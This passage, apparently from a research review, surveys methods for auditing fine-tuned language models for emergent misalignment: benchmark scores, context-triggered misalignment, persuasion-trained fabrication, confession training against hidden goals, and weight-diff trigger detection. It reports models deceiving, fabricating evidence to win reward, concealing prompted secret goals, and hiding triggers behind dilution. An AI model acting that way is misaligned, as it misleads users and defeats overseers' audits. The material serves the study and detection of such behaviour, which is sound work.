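The formula assumes independent answers, but repeated answers to one question are correlated. The equivalent number of independent answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, 800 answers spread over 80 questions are equivalent to about 420 independent answers, while 800 answers to eight questions are equivalent to about 73. Giving both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision, but eight questions still cover very little of what users ask.

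Sampling more answers from a model can't make up for having only one training run either. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to adopt a persona, using the same data but different random seeds. Under one test prompt, some of the models adopted the persona in none of their answers and others in 90%. A developer who only wants to know whether one model is safe to release can test that model alone. But to attribute a habit to the dataset, the developer needs several training runs on that dataset and several on the control.

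### Eight behaviours instead of one score

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues published EMERGE, a benchmark that follows much of this plan, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026). It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: hallucination, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned the models on a control dataset with the same prompts but well-behaved answers, using the same settings and random seed.

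They remove test questions that overlap with the training subject, so a model trained on insecure code doesn't face requests for malware. They also measure coherence, refusals and general ability separately. For a behaviour with rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, they report

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 0% to 20% both give 0.2. These are the averages over the 13 datasets:

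| Model | All behaviours | Hallucination | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

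The matched controls barely shifted, which is good evidence that the bad answers caused the change. Separate scores are useful because a low average can hide a large shift, as it does for deception in Gemma-4-31B. The original models already deceived in 46–70% of the deception tests, though, so that shift of 0.43 is a rise of only 13 to 23 percentage points.

Domingues and colleagues also gave every fine-tuned model the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. The rate of misaligned answers correlated well with the average shift (rank correlation 0.84), but often did not show which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code and on flawed maths both produced a rate of zero, although flawed maths had shifted deception by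 0.31. Hallucinated answers produced a rate of 0.08, compared with 0.18 for bad financial advice, although their overall shift was more than twice as large.

The hallucination score can mislead because it leaves out refusals. If fine-tuning makes a model guess at questions it used to decline, the new errors raise its hallucination rate even if it has forgotten nothing. A model that declines more of its hardest questions also gets a better score. The refusal rate on the same questions helps distinguish these cases. Some of the damage may also be a loss of ability. Ministral lost almost 7 points on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were coherent fell by 27 percentage points, which left a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set to score.

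Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. It may be robust, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their LoRA adapters had less effect on it because they left most of its unusual attention-like layers untouched. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Standard test questions can miss a habit that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that involved fish were dangerous, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

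The result matters because the usual ways to make bad data safer can hide the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o answered standard questions almost perfectly even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Adding a system prompt that asked for answers as Python strings raised the misalignment rate to 25%, and the rate still reached 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better, reducing the rate under the same prompt to 0.4%. After inoculation prompting, even an innocent system prompt, such as one that tells the model to be truthful, can still trigger the misalignment.

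An auditor who has the training data can look for recurring features, such as the subject, the layout, the system prompt or a repeated phrase, and ask each question that tests conduct with and without those features. The control model should get both versions, because an odd layout might change any model's answers. This method can't find a trigger that nobody thought to test. It also makes sense to ask factual questions both ways, since a model could learn to make up facts only when answering in the style of its training data, though Dubiński and colleagues tested conduct, not fabrication.

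### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false answer can be a lie, a sincere mistake or a guess. To tell them apart, the auditor compares it with what the model says when it has no reason to mislead. This means asking about the same fact several times, in neutral wording and in a new conversation:

| Neutral answers | Likely explanation of the false answer |
|---|---|
| Usually true | The model is saying something it represents as false |
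| The same false answer each time | It is mistaken |
| A different answer each time | It has no settled view and is fabricating |

The neutral questions should differ in format from the training data, because a model trained to give false answers to open-ended questions may still pick the true answer when the question is multiple-choice. Belief probes are another check, with the weaknesses already described.

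Wei, Desai and colleagues made this comparison in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A model acting as prosecutor tried to persuade another model, the juror, to convict, and was supposed to use only the evidence supplied. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction. When the juror started at 10%, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

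Wei and colleagues then collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true. One claim, from a murder trial that followed a ghost scare, was that nobody had reported a phantom on the night of the killing. Sometimes the researchers showed the model only the case and the evidence before asking. Other times they interrupted it in its role as prosecutor, just before the point where it had made the claim, and told it to answer truthfully.

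The models rejected some of their own fabrications, which looked like deception, and accepted others as true, which looked like mistakes. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise. But when Wei and colleagues tested every version of the model on the same claims, later versions recognised fewer fabrications, and all versions did worse in the role of prosecutor. Persuasion training therefore seems to have made the models' falsehoods more blatant while making the models worse at noticing them.

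A model may write a false claim without recognising that it is false, then reject the claim when asked about it, because a direct question prompts the model to check. The test therefore shows what a model can recognise but doesn't establish intent. The prompt also contained the evidence needed to check the claim, whereas a model that invents a birthplace may have nothing to check it against.

Wei and colleagues found that training models to detect fabrications didn't make them more honest. The models detected fabrications almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Penalising those tactics more than halved their number, reducing coercion more than distortion, but didn't make the models much better at detecting fabrications. An audit that measures only whether a model can tell true from false would miss that the tactics persisted after the first kind of training and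 fell after the second.

### Training a model to admit false answers

An auditor could also ask a model directly about its habits, but the model might lie. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make such answers more honest. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. The assistant answered each question correctly in one conversation and falsely in another. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly.

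They tested the trained model on much longer tasks in which a system prompt gave it a secret goal and told it not to reveal that goal. In one task, the model worked as a tutor and had to get the user's email address. When asked afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted having one, and when it had none, it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

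The result depended on what the model believed. Li and colleagues built another dataset from very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Most of the honesty on new tasks disappeared when the training conversations admitted errors according to the correct answers, but much of it returned when they followed the model's mistaken beliefs instead. The factually correct admissions were false according to those beliefs, so a developer who writes admissions for facts the model can't check may be teaching it little about honesty.

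The false answers in the first turn were also necessary. Training only on the admissions removed most of the benefit, while training only on the false answers lowered the model's accuracy at admitting them from 99% to 72%. The full method also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%, which may explain some of its willingness to reveal secrets.

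The training didn't stop the model from pursuing secret goals, so it is useful for auditing but doesn't fix the behavior. Developers can leave the deployed model unchanged and have a trained copy answer questions about its transcripts, but the copy detected somewhat fewer secret goals, recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with a decoy. Li and colleagues tested goals stated in a prompt rather than habits acquired in training, and a model can't report that it fabricates if it doesn't know that it does.

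### Comparing the models' internals

An auditor who has the weights of both models can look for changes without choosing test questions first. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = mean of (h after − h before)

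They then translated δ into the words it made most likely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the web texts had nothing to do with finance. Adding δ to the activations made the model write text resembling its training data. An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only talk to the models.

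Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, so dilution can hide a narrow dataset from this method as well as from standard questions about conduct. A readable trace is mainly useful for deciding what to test. An auditor who learns from it that a model was trained on finance, for example, still doesn't know whether the model gives bad advice on other subjects.

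Another method compares the models' weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes Watch the Weights, which finds the strongest directions that fine-tuning added to each layer and flags prompts that activate them. It caught up to 100% of requests containing a planted trigger, with false alarms below 1%. That figure isn't comparable with the agent's success at identifying what a whole model was trained on. Methods that search for differences also need to be tested on models that have none. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which looks for features that changed between two models, reports no sign of spurious differences in a test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

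### Where current models stand

Some benchmarks now score fabrication and abstention separately. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalises wrong answers but not refusals, and gives a net score from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67, even after Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, so even the most accurate model still tends to guess when it lacks the answer.

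Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, meaning that when it couldn't give the right answer, it almost always declined or gave only a partial one. But LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model that presumably stores far fewer facts, came third with 8%. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A low rate may mean that a model declines mainly when it would otherwise be wrong, or only that it rarely answers.

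Developers also report such changes in system cards, which describe a new model's test results. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. It was also more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Successive releases differ in many ways, so comparing them can reveal a change in habits but can't link it to particular training data.
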